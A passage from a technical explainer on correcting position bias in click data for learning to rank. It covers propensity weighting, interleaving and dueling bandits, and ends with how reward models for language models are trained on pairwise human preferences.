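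The proof requires p to be above zero for every relevant item. If nobody ever looks at rank 50, the items there get no clicks, and no weight can correct for that. The propensities must also be right. If the developer puts B's propensity at 0.4 instead of 0.2, its 120 clicks count as 300 instead of 600, and it ties with A. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) gives the general formula for the relative error: (true propensity − estimated propensity) / estimated propensity. For B this is −0.5, so its total is half what it should be. An estimate of 0.1 would double the total to 1,200, which is more than the number of searches.

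Users also click on irrelevant results and skip relevant ones. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough clicks, these errors don't change the order of the weighted totals if they are equally common at every rank. Suppose users click every relevant result they see and 10% of the irrelevant ones. The weighted totals become 370 for A and 640 for B, both too high but still in the right order.

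Joachims and colleagues modified the Ranking SVM to train a ranking function. In place of the skip-above rule, each click produces a constraint that the clicked result should score higher than every other candidate for that query, typically a few hundred. These pairs include items below the click, so they no longer all contradict the displayed order. The method also divides the slack by the click's propensity, which compensates for the items that users missed. It works even when no query repeats, because it corrects single clicks instead of averaging many clicks on the same result.

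### The cost of large weights

Weighting magnifies random variation in clicks as well as users' preferences. If the 1,000 searches were repeated many times, B's weighted total would average 600 with a standard deviation of 51. If every user saw B, the standard deviation would be only 15. Measuring B's relevance with that same precision therefore takes 11 times as many searches when clicks are weighted. At a propensity of 0.01, one stray click would count as much as 100 clicks at the top.

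Joachims and colleagues measured this trade-off with simulated clicks on a Yahoo dataset that has human relevance labels. Their simulated users saw the result at rank r with probability 1/r, and about a third of their clicks went to irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the ranking trained with weights approached the quality of one trained on all of the labels, while the ranking trained without weights hardly improved. When there were few clicks, however, the unweighted method did better because its results varied less.

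The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every propensity below a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 0.25, each click on B counts as four. B's total is then 480, with a standard deviation of 41, so B still beats A. With a limit of 0.5, B's total is 240 and A wins. A limit of 1 removes the correction. Joachims and colleagues chose the limit by testing several values on separate clicks, and clipping improved their results on small datasets. They also found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, but underestimating them could seriously harm the results.

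A *doubly robust* estimator can remove much of the bias that clipping introduces. It starts with a model's prediction of each item's relevance and uses the weighted clicks only to correct that prediction. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) adapted this method to position bias. In a simplified version, suppose that the model predicts a relevance of 0.5 for B. The developer then expects 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 clicks, but B gets 120. At the full weight of five, the 20 extra clicks add 100 to the predicted total of 500, which gives the correct 600. If propensities are clipped at 0.5, each extra click has a weight of two, so the 20 clicks add only 40, for a total of 540. This is much closer to 600 than the 240 from clipping alone, and the standard deviation is the same.

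*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) describes doubly robust estimators as unbiased if either the propensity or the prediction is accurate. This protection is weaker for clicks because the log does not record whether a user saw an unclicked item. If the developer puts B's propensity at 0.4 and does not clip, the simplified estimate is 300 whatever the model predicts.

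### Estimating the propensities

The most direct way to estimate propensities is to move results between ranks at random. Under the examination model, an item's click rate changes with its rank only because the propensity changes. If a result gets clicks in 30% of searches at rank 1 and in 6% at rank 5, the propensity at rank 5 is a fifth of that at rank 1. The ratio is enough, since multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

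Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21, which disturbs users less than shuffling the whole list. The smallest propensity they estimated was about 0.12. They then trained on about 7,200 ordinary clicks from 21 days, and merged the learned ranking with each of two others to see which ranking's results users clicked more.

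| Weighted ranking against | More clicks on weighted | Fewer clicks on weighted | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-made ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The same method without weights | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). The comparison with the unweighted method is more informative, because the two rankings differ only in whether the correction was applied.

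A second source of estimates is old logs in which different rankers happened to put the same document at different ranks for the same query. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* uses three versions of this technique, called *intervention harvesting*. One compares neighbouring ranks, one compares each rank with a fixed rank, and one compares all pairs of ranks. Harvesting doesn't change the results users see, but its estimates can be wrong if a document moved for a reason that also affected its clicks. For example, an engine might promote a news story on the day when many people want to read it.

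Developers can also estimate propensity and relevance together from ordinary logs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) describes a *dual learning algorithm* that trains two models. The first estimates relevance by dividing clicks by the second's current propensity estimates, and the second estimates propensity by dividing clicks by the first's current relevance estimates. Another method, regression EM, estimates how likely each explanation for a missing click is. If B's current estimates are 0.2 for propensity and 0.6 for relevance, the probability that an unclicked B was relevant but unseen is (0.6 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.12), or 55%. The method trains on these probabilities, updates its estimates and repeats.

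Islam and colleagues correct for position without using propensities. They predict each item's past rank from its features, then use the gap between the predicted and actual rank to adjust the model of clicks. The gap alone can't separate the effect of position from that of relevance, so they combine it with the item's features and rely on rankings being noisier in some cases, such as new items or rare queries, than in others. They report better rankings than earlier methods on benchmark and industrial data.

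### When rank is not enough

In the examination model, all users have the same chance of seeing rank 5, whatever results are above it. In the *cascade model*, users read down the list, click the first relevant result and leave, so their chance of seeing a result depends on the results above it. If A is at rank 1 and B at rank 2, 70% of users reach B, since A satisfies the other 30%. If a result relevant to 90% of users replaces A, only 10% reach B, still at rank 2.

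Under the cascade model, the skip-above rule is exactly right, because users have seen and rejected everything above their click. But the model allows only one click per list. The *dependent click model* lets users continue after a click, and in the *user browsing model* the chance that a user sees a result depends on its rank and its distance from the last click. Joachims and colleagues expected that many such models could supply the propensities for weighting.

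People also read differently. Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, point out that most methods assume an average user. Giving each user a separate propensity increases the variance of the estimates, so they developed a weighting method that accounts for differences between users but has lower variance.

Trust bias requires a different kind of correction. Suppose that 20% of users who see an irrelevant result at rank 1 click it anyway because the engine put it first. A would then get 300 clicks from people who find it relevant and 140 from the other 700, for a total of 440. A result that nobody finds relevant would get 200 clicks in the same place, and no positive weight can turn 200 into zero. The developer has to subtract 200 from each total and then divide by 0.8, which gives 300 for A and 0 for the irrelevant result. This *affine* correction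 needs two numbers for each rank instead of one. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) argues that most methods still represent all user behaviour with a single propensity, which makes it hard to correct position bias and trust bias together.

### When logs cannot separate position from relevance

If A always appears at rank 1 and B always at rank 5, A may have received 300 clicks to B's 120 because users prefer it, because it was shown higher, or both.

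| | A's relevance | Propensity at rank 5 | B's relevance | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few users reach rank 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300 | 120 |
| Most users reach rank 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 300 | 120 |

Both explanations fit the log perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions about which result is better. More searches with the same list would never show which explanation is correct. Showing A at rank 5 for a while would, because A would get clicks in 6% of searches if few users reach that rank and in 18% if most do.

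*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which a click log is sufficient to determine relevance. The condition uses a graph with a point for each rank and a link between two points if the same item, or one with identical features, has appeared at both ranks. Relevance is *identifiable*, meaning that the clicks determine it up to a constant multiple, if and only if there is a path between every two points. Nine links can connect ten ranks, so most items never have to be shown at more than one rank.

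The condition becomes harder to meet as developers correct for more than rank. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, give the example of five positions, three types of content and two types of device, which make 30 combinations that all have to be connected. In the extreme case where every display has a unique combination, a model could assign every item the same relevance and fit all the clicks using only how the items were displayed. Chen and colleagues found disconnected data in a real search log, TianGong-ST, and suggest two repairs. An engine can swap a few items between disconnected ranks, preferably items that get enough clicks in both places to give a reliable comparison. Or the developer can treat two ranks as having the same propensity, which needs no new data but introduces an error if the propensities differ.

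Hager and colleagues studied *two-tower models*, which companies such as Airbnb and YouTube have used. One neural network (the relevance tower) scores the item from its features, and another (the bias tower) scores its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, the developer discards the bias tower and ranks items by the relevance score alone. Researchers had noticed that these models got worse when trained on clicks collected from a better search engine, which is a problem because most companies try to improve their search engines.

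This is partly because a good engine with a fixed ranking rarely shows the same item at different ranks. But Hager and colleagues prove that the same item doesn't have to appear at different ranks if items with similar features do and the model must give similar items similar scores. In simulations with a million search sessions and a fixed ranking, models that scored documents from their features recovered the true position bias, while a model with a separate relevance value for each query-document pair could not.

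These successes depended on a model that matched how the simulated users behaved. In other simulations, Hager and colleagues trained a linear model on non-linear preferences, or hid 36 of the 136 features that the engine had used to rank the documents. The models' estimates of position bias were then wrong, and the errors grew as the ranking became less random. The engine had systematically placed certain documents at certain ranks, so some of the errors in estimating relevance carried over into the estimates of position bias. Adding features can reduce such errors, but also makes similar items less likely to appear at different ranks. Weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of appearing at the rank where it was shown removed most of the extra error, except when the ranking was completely fixed.

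A related weakness is that most methods report a single best estimate even when many others fit the clicks equally well. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis use a model that gives a range of plausible values for each propensity and relevance, and in their experiments it reflected uncertainty about clicks on new data. They treat the ranges as a useful approximation because, in theory, training could shrink every range to a single point.

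### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, which usually follow the same model that the correction assumes. The Baidu dataset allows a harder test because it has real clicks for training and expert grades for evaluation. Zou, Mao and colleagues released it in 2022 with a first comparison, in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*. They trained language models to rank documents from clicks, with and without corrections, and scored them by DCG over the top ten results. The uncorrected model scored 6.17, inverse propensity weighting 6.19 and the dual learning algorithm 6.24. The dual learning algorithm helped on frequent queries, where it scored 9.15 against 8.81, but not on rare ones.

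*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* found serious problems with this comparison. Ordering the documents randomly scores about 6.69, better than every model in the comparison. The propensities used for weighting came from a software package, not from Baidu's own clicks. More than a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for.

For the retest, the researchers removed the placeholders and trained on about 1.8 million search sessions. Four methods of estimating position bias, three by harvesting and one by regression EM, gave similar results and showed that clicks depended strongly on rank. The researchers then trained each ranker five times and compared its rankings with expert grades for 6,985 queries. The table gives the results for rankers that used features from the researchers' own language model.

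| How the ranker learns from clicks | Correction | Agreement with experts (DCG, higher is better) | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | None | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| One result at a time | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| One result at a time | Regression EM | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| One result at a time | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Whole list together | None | 7.84 | – |
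| Whole list together | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.89 | – |
| Whole list together | Dual learning algorithm | 7.89 | – |
| Pairs of results | None | 8.23 | – |
| Pairs of results | Pairwise version of weighting | 8.22 | – |

Better click prediction did not reliably mean better agreement with experts. Every correction in the first group improved click prediction, but weighting made the ranking worse. Corrections changed the DCG by about 0.1 at most, whereas learning from pairs instead of single results raised it by about 0.7. When the researchers trained entire language models on clicks, the best one used no correction and scored 8.48, compared with 7.45 for the same model with weighting.

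None of these models matched the 9.54 scored by BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and does not use clicks. Some of the rankers had each document's BM25 score as an input, and after training on clicks they still did worse than BM25 alone.

Niu, Mao and colleagues found slightly more favourable results in a separate evaluation on Baidu's clicks, *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*. They compared weights from three click models, using about a million sessions from 2022.

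| Source of the weights | Fit to clicks (log-likelihood, higher is better) | Agreement with experts (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | – | 0.514 |
| Dependent click model | −0.251 | 0.513 |
| Examination model | −0.206 | 0.520 |
| User browsing model | −0.195 | 0.488 |

The click model that fitted the clicks best produced the worst ranking, so developers shouldn't choose propensities by click prediction alone. The dual learning algorithm scored about 0.520 to 0.522 with all three click models, which suggests it is less sensitive to the choice of click model. All the rankers, including the one without weights, used features from a language model that had already learned from corrected clicks, so the comparison may understate how much correction helps.

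The best ranker trained on clicks scored 0.536. Because users had not clicked some relevant results, it used the dual learning algorithm to re-estimate the click labels and then trained again on the new ones. Rankers trained on expert grades for other queries scored 0.533 and 0.535, so clicks worked as well here as a modest number of expert grades.

### Why the Baidu results were weak

Zou and colleagues suggested that clicks from a good search engine may have less position bias than the corrections assume, but the retest found a strong bias. Four methods also gave similar propensities in the retest, which makes a lack of identifiability seem unlikely. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because all four rely on the examination model and could share its errors.

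A mismatch between training and testing probably explains more. Users can click only on the ten results they see, while the experts graded the top 30 candidates and then every thirtieth one down to rank 990. Rankers trained on clicks had therefore seen few documents as poor as those in the test. BM25 can rank many of these low because they lack the query's words. Also, only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data.

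Users and experts may also want different things. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that even their 80-page guide for graders can conflict with users' preferences. On medical questions, for example, users may care most about a source's authority, while the general guidelines put more weight on how current it is. The live test on the scientific search engine measured success by users' clicks, which may partly explain why correction helped there but did so little for agreement with Baidu's experts.

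## Changing the display so that a click is a fair comparison

A search engine can also make the comparison fair by showing each item in a pair above the other equally often, so that it doesn't need to estimate how often people look at each rank. Reversing a random half of the lists does this, but it makes the results much worse for users, so researchers have looked for smaller changes.

### Swapping neighbours

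Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, propose a method called FairPairs, which moves no result by more than one rank. For each search, the engine takes these steps:

1. It ranks the results as usual.
2. It tosses a coin to decide how to pair them: either 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, or 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on.
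3. It tosses another coin for each pair, and swaps the two results if the coin lands heads.
4. It shows the list. If the user clicks the lower result of a pair, it records a preference for that result over the one above it.

Suppose the usual order is A, B, C, D, E, F, the pairs are A–B, C–D and E–F, and only C and D swap places. The user sees A, B, D, C, E, F. A click on C records C over D, while a click on D records nothing. The skip-above rule would also record C over A and B, but FairPairs records preferences only within a pair, and in this search C is paired with D.

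One such record is no more reliable than any other skip-above pair, but the totals can be compared fairly. If C gets 60 clicks in 500 searches with D just above it, and D gets 40 clicks in 500 searches with C just above it, position can't explain the difference.

Radlinski and Joachims prove that, on average, the more relevant result of a pair gets more clicks from the lower place, however strong the position bias is. The proof needs two assumptions:

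- **Only relevance matters.** Users respond to how relevant the results are, not to which pages they are. This fails if people skip a page they already know, or if a snippet makes a page look better than it is.
- **A result's own relevance matters more than its neighbour's.** Making the lower result more relevant must add more to its clicks than making the upper result more relevant by the same amount.

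The second assumption is necessary because a swap changes both places at once. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the user clicks the lower result when the upper one is as relevant as x and the lower one is as relevant as y. Then

P(D, C) − P(C, D) = [P(D, C) − P(D, D)] − [P(C, D) − P(D, D)]

If C is the more relevant result, the left-hand bracket is the increase in clicks on the lower place from having a better result in it, and the right-hand bracket is the increase from having a better result above it. Radlinski and Joachims found that the right-hand bracket was slightly positive, although a good result might be expected to draw clicks away from the next one. This was apparently because a very poor result makes people give up on the list. The right-hand bracket was still much smaller than the left-hand one, so the assumption held.

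Radlinski and Joachims ran FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for arXiv, which then held about 350,000 academic papers, and recorded 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They had no relevance labels, so they randomly swapped the 50th result with one of the top eight and assumed that the 50th was usually worse. Raw click rates would have been misleading, because users clicked the 50th result more than 5% of the time when it appeared first or second, but clicked the fifth result in its usual place for only about 5% of queries. FairPairs produced the expected preferences, and the difference was significant for each of the top five pairs of ranks. This was an easy test, though, because most decisions about a ranking involve results much closer in quality than the 5th and the 50th.

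A second theorem guarantees that if a perfect ranking function exists and the engine has enough data on every pair, a learner trained to minimise the number of violated preferences will find that function. Skip-above pairs from a fixed display have no such guarantee. But FairPairs collects data slowly, because a click on the top result never counts, and a click anywhere else counts only half the time, and then for just one pair.

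### Merging two rankings

Developers often need to know which of two whole rankings is better. Interleaving, which Joachims used to test Striver, merges the two rankings into one list and credits each click to one or the other.

In *balanced interleaving*, the engine picks at random which ranking goes first. It then alternates between the two rankings, working down each and adding every result that is not yet on the combined list. To assign credit, the developer takes the lowest result the user clicked and finds the smallest k for which at least one ranking has that result in its top k. The ranking with more of the clicked results in its top k wins.

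This can mislead. Suppose ranking 1 is A, B, C and ranking 2 is B, C, A. Users see A, B, C half of the time and B, A, C the other half. A click on A is a win for ranking 1. A click on B or C is a win for ranking 2, which places both higher than ranking 1 does. If users click one result at random, ranking 2 will therefore win two times out of three, although such clicks contain no information about quality.

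*Team-draft interleaving* avoids this by copying the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin decides which ranking picks first, and each ranking adds its highest result that is not yet on the list. A click counts for the ranking that picked the result. For the same two rankings, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| First pick in round one | First pick in round two | List shown | Credited to ranking 1 | Credited to ranking 2 |
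|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | Ranking 1 | A, B, C | A, C | B |
| Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | A, B, C | A | B, C |
| Ranking 2 | Ranking 1 | B, A, C | A, C | B |
| Ranking 2 | Ranking 2 | B, A, C | A | B, C |

Random clicks now produce a tie on average. Clicks from people who want only C also produce a tie on average, even though ranking 2 is better for them because it puts C higher. Balanced interleaving would have detected that difference.

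### How well interleaving works

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested both methods on the arXiv search engine in 2008, in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* They deliberately made some rankings worse, so they knew in advance which should win. None of eight ordinary measures, including the number of clicks and the share of searches without a click, reliably reflected the rankings' quality at the sample sizes they had, but both forms of interleaving did.

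The usual alternative to interleaving is an *A/B test*, which shows each ranking to a different group of users. People vary widely in how they click, so an A/B test needs a lot of data to separate the effect of the ranking from differences between the groups. Interleaving lets the same person choose between the two rankings. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) uses data from two major commercial search engines and a scientific one. In five paired experiments, A/B tests needed 145 times as much data as interleaving to reach statistical significance. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* describes a corrected form of balanced interleaving that was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests in ten experiments on shopping searches.

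Interleaving's sensitivity is useful only if it picks the better ranking. In *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons*, Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski (2015) examined 38 pairs of rankings that a commercial search engine had compared in 2014 using both interleaving and A/B tests, with over three billion clicks in total. They also tried counting only "satisfied" clicks, which a classifier identified from how long the user stayed on the page, how readable it was, and the topics of the page and query. The table shows how often the two methods chose the same ranking.

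| What the A/B test measured | Interleaving, all clicks | Interleaving, satisfied clicks only |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click | 63% | 84% |
| Searches with a satisfied click | 71% | 87% |
| Searches with a satisfied click on the top result | 76% | 82% |
| Time to first click | 53% | 47% |
| Time to first satisfied click on the top result | 42% | 53% |

Interleaving would agree with the A/B tests 50% of the time by chance, and with only 38 comparisons, agreement below about 68% is not clearly better than that. Ordinary interleaving was therefore a mediocre predictor of the A/B results. Counting only satisfied clicks made it a good predictor of measures based on clicks, but it did not predict how quickly people found something. Still, an A/B test with as few searches as the interleaving experiment would have agreed with the full A/B test only about 60% of the time.

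### Choosing among many rankings

A developer with many candidate rankings wants to find the best one without showing the poor ones for longer than necessary. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) treats this as a variant of the *bandit problem*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. In a *dueling bandits* problem, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one won. Here the options are rankings, and clicks on an interleaved list determine the winner.

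*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) models option i as beating option j with probability 1/2 + Δ(i, j). The regret for a round is the sum of the best option's leads over the two options compared. If the best ranking beats X 60% of the time and Y 55% of the time, comparing X with Y gives a regret of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Comparing the best ranking with X gives 0.10, and comparing the best ranking with itself gives zero. The learner therefore has to make some comparisons that add regret to identify the best option, then stop making them.

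Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, give an algorithm whose regret is the lowest possible, up to a constant factor. With K options and a smallest lead of Δ, the total over n rounds grows in proportion to

(K/Δ) × log n

Going from a thousand searches to a million only doubles this figure, but halving the smallest lead also doubles it. Beat the Mean, a later method by Yue and Joachims, compares the ranking with the fewest comparisons so far with a random one of those not yet eliminated, and eliminates rankings that have clearly done worse than the rest.

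These guarantees require the options to have a consistent order. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C between 70% and 80% of the time. Real users' preferences may not meet this requirement, especially if different people prefer different rankings. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) keeps the logarithmic growth under much weaker assumptions. Many such methods need only a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half of the time, but there isn't one if the top options form a cycle. *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016) extends the approach to comparing several rankings at once.

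### Letting the user supply the alternative

In *coactive learning*, the system chooses one option and the user's behaviour supplies the other, whereas in a dueling bandits problem the system chooses both. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives the example of a search engine that shows results A, B, C, D to a user who clicks B and D. The engine infers that this user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This ranking only has to be better than the one shown, even if it isn't the best possible. Corrections to machine translations and users' edits to AI-written text work in the same way.

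Let U be the value of a ranking to the user, y the ranking shown, y′ the ranking inferred from the clicks and y* the best possible ranking. Shivaswamy and Joachims call the feedback α-informative if

U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α × (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ

where α is between 0 and 1, and ξ is a slack for mistakes. If the ranking shown is worth 4 and the best is worth 10, feedback with α = 0.25 and no slack must imply a ranking worth at least 5.5. The engine never observes any of these values and doesn't need to know α.

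Their algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, describes each ranking y for a query x by a list of features φ(x, y). It shows the ranking with the highest w · φ(x, y), then updates the weights:

w ← w + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)

For example, suppose a ranking's features are the weighted sum of its documents' features, with weights of 1 for first place and 0.63 for second. If the engine shows A above B and the user clicks B, the update adds 0.37 times the difference between B's features and A's. This is a small step along the same difference vector that the Ranking SVM uses.

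If the true value of a ranking is w* · φ(x, y) for some unknown weights w*, the average regret over T searches, meaning the average shortfall from the best ranking, is at most

(sum of the slacks)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

where R is the greatest possible length of φ and ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. With no slack, cutting this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many searches, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Weaker feedback, with half the α, doubles the bound. If users keep making mistakes at a steady rate, the slack term never disappears.

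Coactive learning's feedback always contradicts the displayed list, as skip-above pairs do, but it needs no random swaps because the engine keeps showing users lists based on what it has learned. If it wrongly reversed a good list, users would start clicking near the bottom of the new one, and the updates would push the weights back. But when the list is already the best possible, any click that reorders it produces an inferred ranking that is no better, and the bound counts any loss as slack.

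To check that clicks imply better rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from the 16 students in the second phase of the Cornell experiment. For each question, they took the results of the student's first query and moved everything the student had clicked, on that list or a later one, to the top. They scored the original and new rankings by DCG, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. Most ties arose because the student had clicked nothing or only the top result. The pattern was similar whether Google's results were in normal, swapped or reversed order.

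Some of this improvement may not come from the students' choices, since later queries tend to return better results anyway. The study also doesn't measure α, which determines how fast the engine learns.

*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) describes an earlier simulation on Yahoo's labelled search data, in which the preference perceptron had lower regret than a Ranking SVM retrained at intervals. The perceptron took about 30 minutes to run, compared with about 20 hours for the SVM. However, the simulated users inspected up to 25 results and moved the five with the highest relevance labels to the top, which is far more careful feedback than a click.

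### The cost to users

FairPairs puts the usual top result second in a quarter of searches and moves most other results by one rank in half of them. The harm seems small, except when the top result is the only one the user wants. Interleaving can do more harm, because an untested ranking may supply the first result in half of the lists. But an A/B test shows some users only the untested ranking, and usually runs for longer. In the experiments that Schuth and colleagues studied, each A/B test involved about 80 times as many searches as the matching interleaving experiment.

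Comparing two results disrupts the ranking more the further apart they are. Comparing the 1st result with the 2nd only requires swapping them, but comparing it with the 50th requires moving the 50th near the top, as Radlinski and Joachims did. They suggest occasionally inserting random documents to cover every pair, and acknowledge that there are probably much more efficient ways to explore. Intervention harvesting uses the logs of past rankers, so it needs no new randomisation. Agarwal, Zaitsev, Wang and colleagues (2018) used it to estimate propensities for arXiv's search engine and Google Drive. But it can't help with a document that none of those rankers showed. Carterette and Chandar point out this problem in *Offline Comparative Evaluation with Incremental, Minimally-Invasive Online Feedback* for any new ranker that retrieves unfamiliar documents.

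Some comparisons can't be made whatever the engine displays. FairPairs can't fairly compare results from successive queries, because users see them at different times and after learning different things. If nobody clicks, none of these methods can distinguish a page that answered the question in its snippets from a page of useless results. Even a click usually compares two snippets rather than two documents.

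## Reward models trained on pairwise human judgements

The standard way to train a reward model is to pay people to read two texts and name the better one, so the developer doesn't have to infer their preferences from clicks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used pairwise comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for.

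Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the same method:

1. A language model writes several responses to one prompt. The 33,207 training prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and labellers wrote the rest.
2. A labeller reads the responses and ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, choosing those who did well on a screening test.
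3. The reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, learns scores that fit the labellers' preferences.
4. The system answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the original model limits how far the system can exploit errors in the scores.

In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

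OpenAI asked for rankings because they produce comparisons faster. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, but the pairs from one ranking overlap, as the pairs from one click do. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each response could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking at once, and they divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses has no more weight than a ranking of four.

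### One comparison, step by step

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a strength of e^r, where r is its score. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that a reward model gives to the labeller's choice depends only on the difference between its scores for the two options, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is that probability.

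Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, but the labeller prefers A. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. To reduce the loss fastest, training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, which is the step size times 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.37 and B falls to 1.63, which raises the probability to 0.43 and lowers the loss to 0.84. The model still favours B. If it had scored A at 3 and B at 1, the same step size would have moved each score by only 0.06.

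In practice, the step changes the weights of a neural network rather than the two scores directly, so it also changes the scores of other responses, including ones nobody has read.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101 and 102 would have given the same loss as 1 and 2. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 100 to every score for one prompt and subtract 50 from every score for another without changing any predicted preference. If an answer about cooking scores 5 and an answer about law scores 2, this doesn't show that the cooking answer is better, or that either is good. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero, but a single shift can't make scores comparable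 between prompts.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so developers could use an ordinary classifier instead of a Bradley-Terry model. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the size of the differences between scores matters too.

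The formula also assigns almost no probability to mistakes when two scores are far apart, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is clear. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

### Where the pairs come from

This is also RankNet's loss, so a developer could use the same formula for "link 4 over link 1" and "response A over response B". The two preferences differ in how they arise.

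| | Skip-above pair from a click | Pairwise human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the pair? | The search engine and the user's click together | The developer, before anyone answers |
| Did the person read both items? | Usually only the snippets, and sometimes not both | Expected, but hard to check |
| Is the order random? | No, unless the engine swaps results | It can be, at almost no cost |
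| Can the person abstain? | Yes, but the log doesn't show why | Often, by choosing a tie or skipping the task |
| What is the question? | None; the user is looking for something | Which response is better, under written guidelines |
| Who answers? | The person who typed the query | Usually a paid labeller who guesses what the user wanted |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing | Under a cent for a two-second clip, far more for long texts |

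The most important difference is when the pair is chosen. A developer picks two responses in advance and records the answer whichever one wins, whereas the skip-above rule records a preference only if the lower item wins. That is why the most popular item could come last in the example with three search results. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several copies of their reward model disagreed, to learn more from each answer. Choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks, but it didn't favour either answer.

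Developers can reintroduce selection bias by discarding comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 40,476 comparisons for which Nvidia collected three to five judgements each. They removed every comparison in which anyone said neither response was valid, or in which even the three closest judgements were far apart. This left fewer careless judgements, but also fewer questions on which people really differ.

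People comparing two responses are expected to read both, but *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some visitors may vote without doing so carefully. Paid labellers have more reason to read, but they don't know the user's situation. OpenAI's labellers couldn't see why a customer had sent a prompt, and had instructions to skip a task if its purpose was very unclear. Labellers' judgements also depend on their instructions. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of responses could get opposite verdicts.

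The work required for each comparison varies with the material. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Nvidia's annotators read responses averaging about 1,700 characters each, often after a long conversation, and wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

### How often people agree

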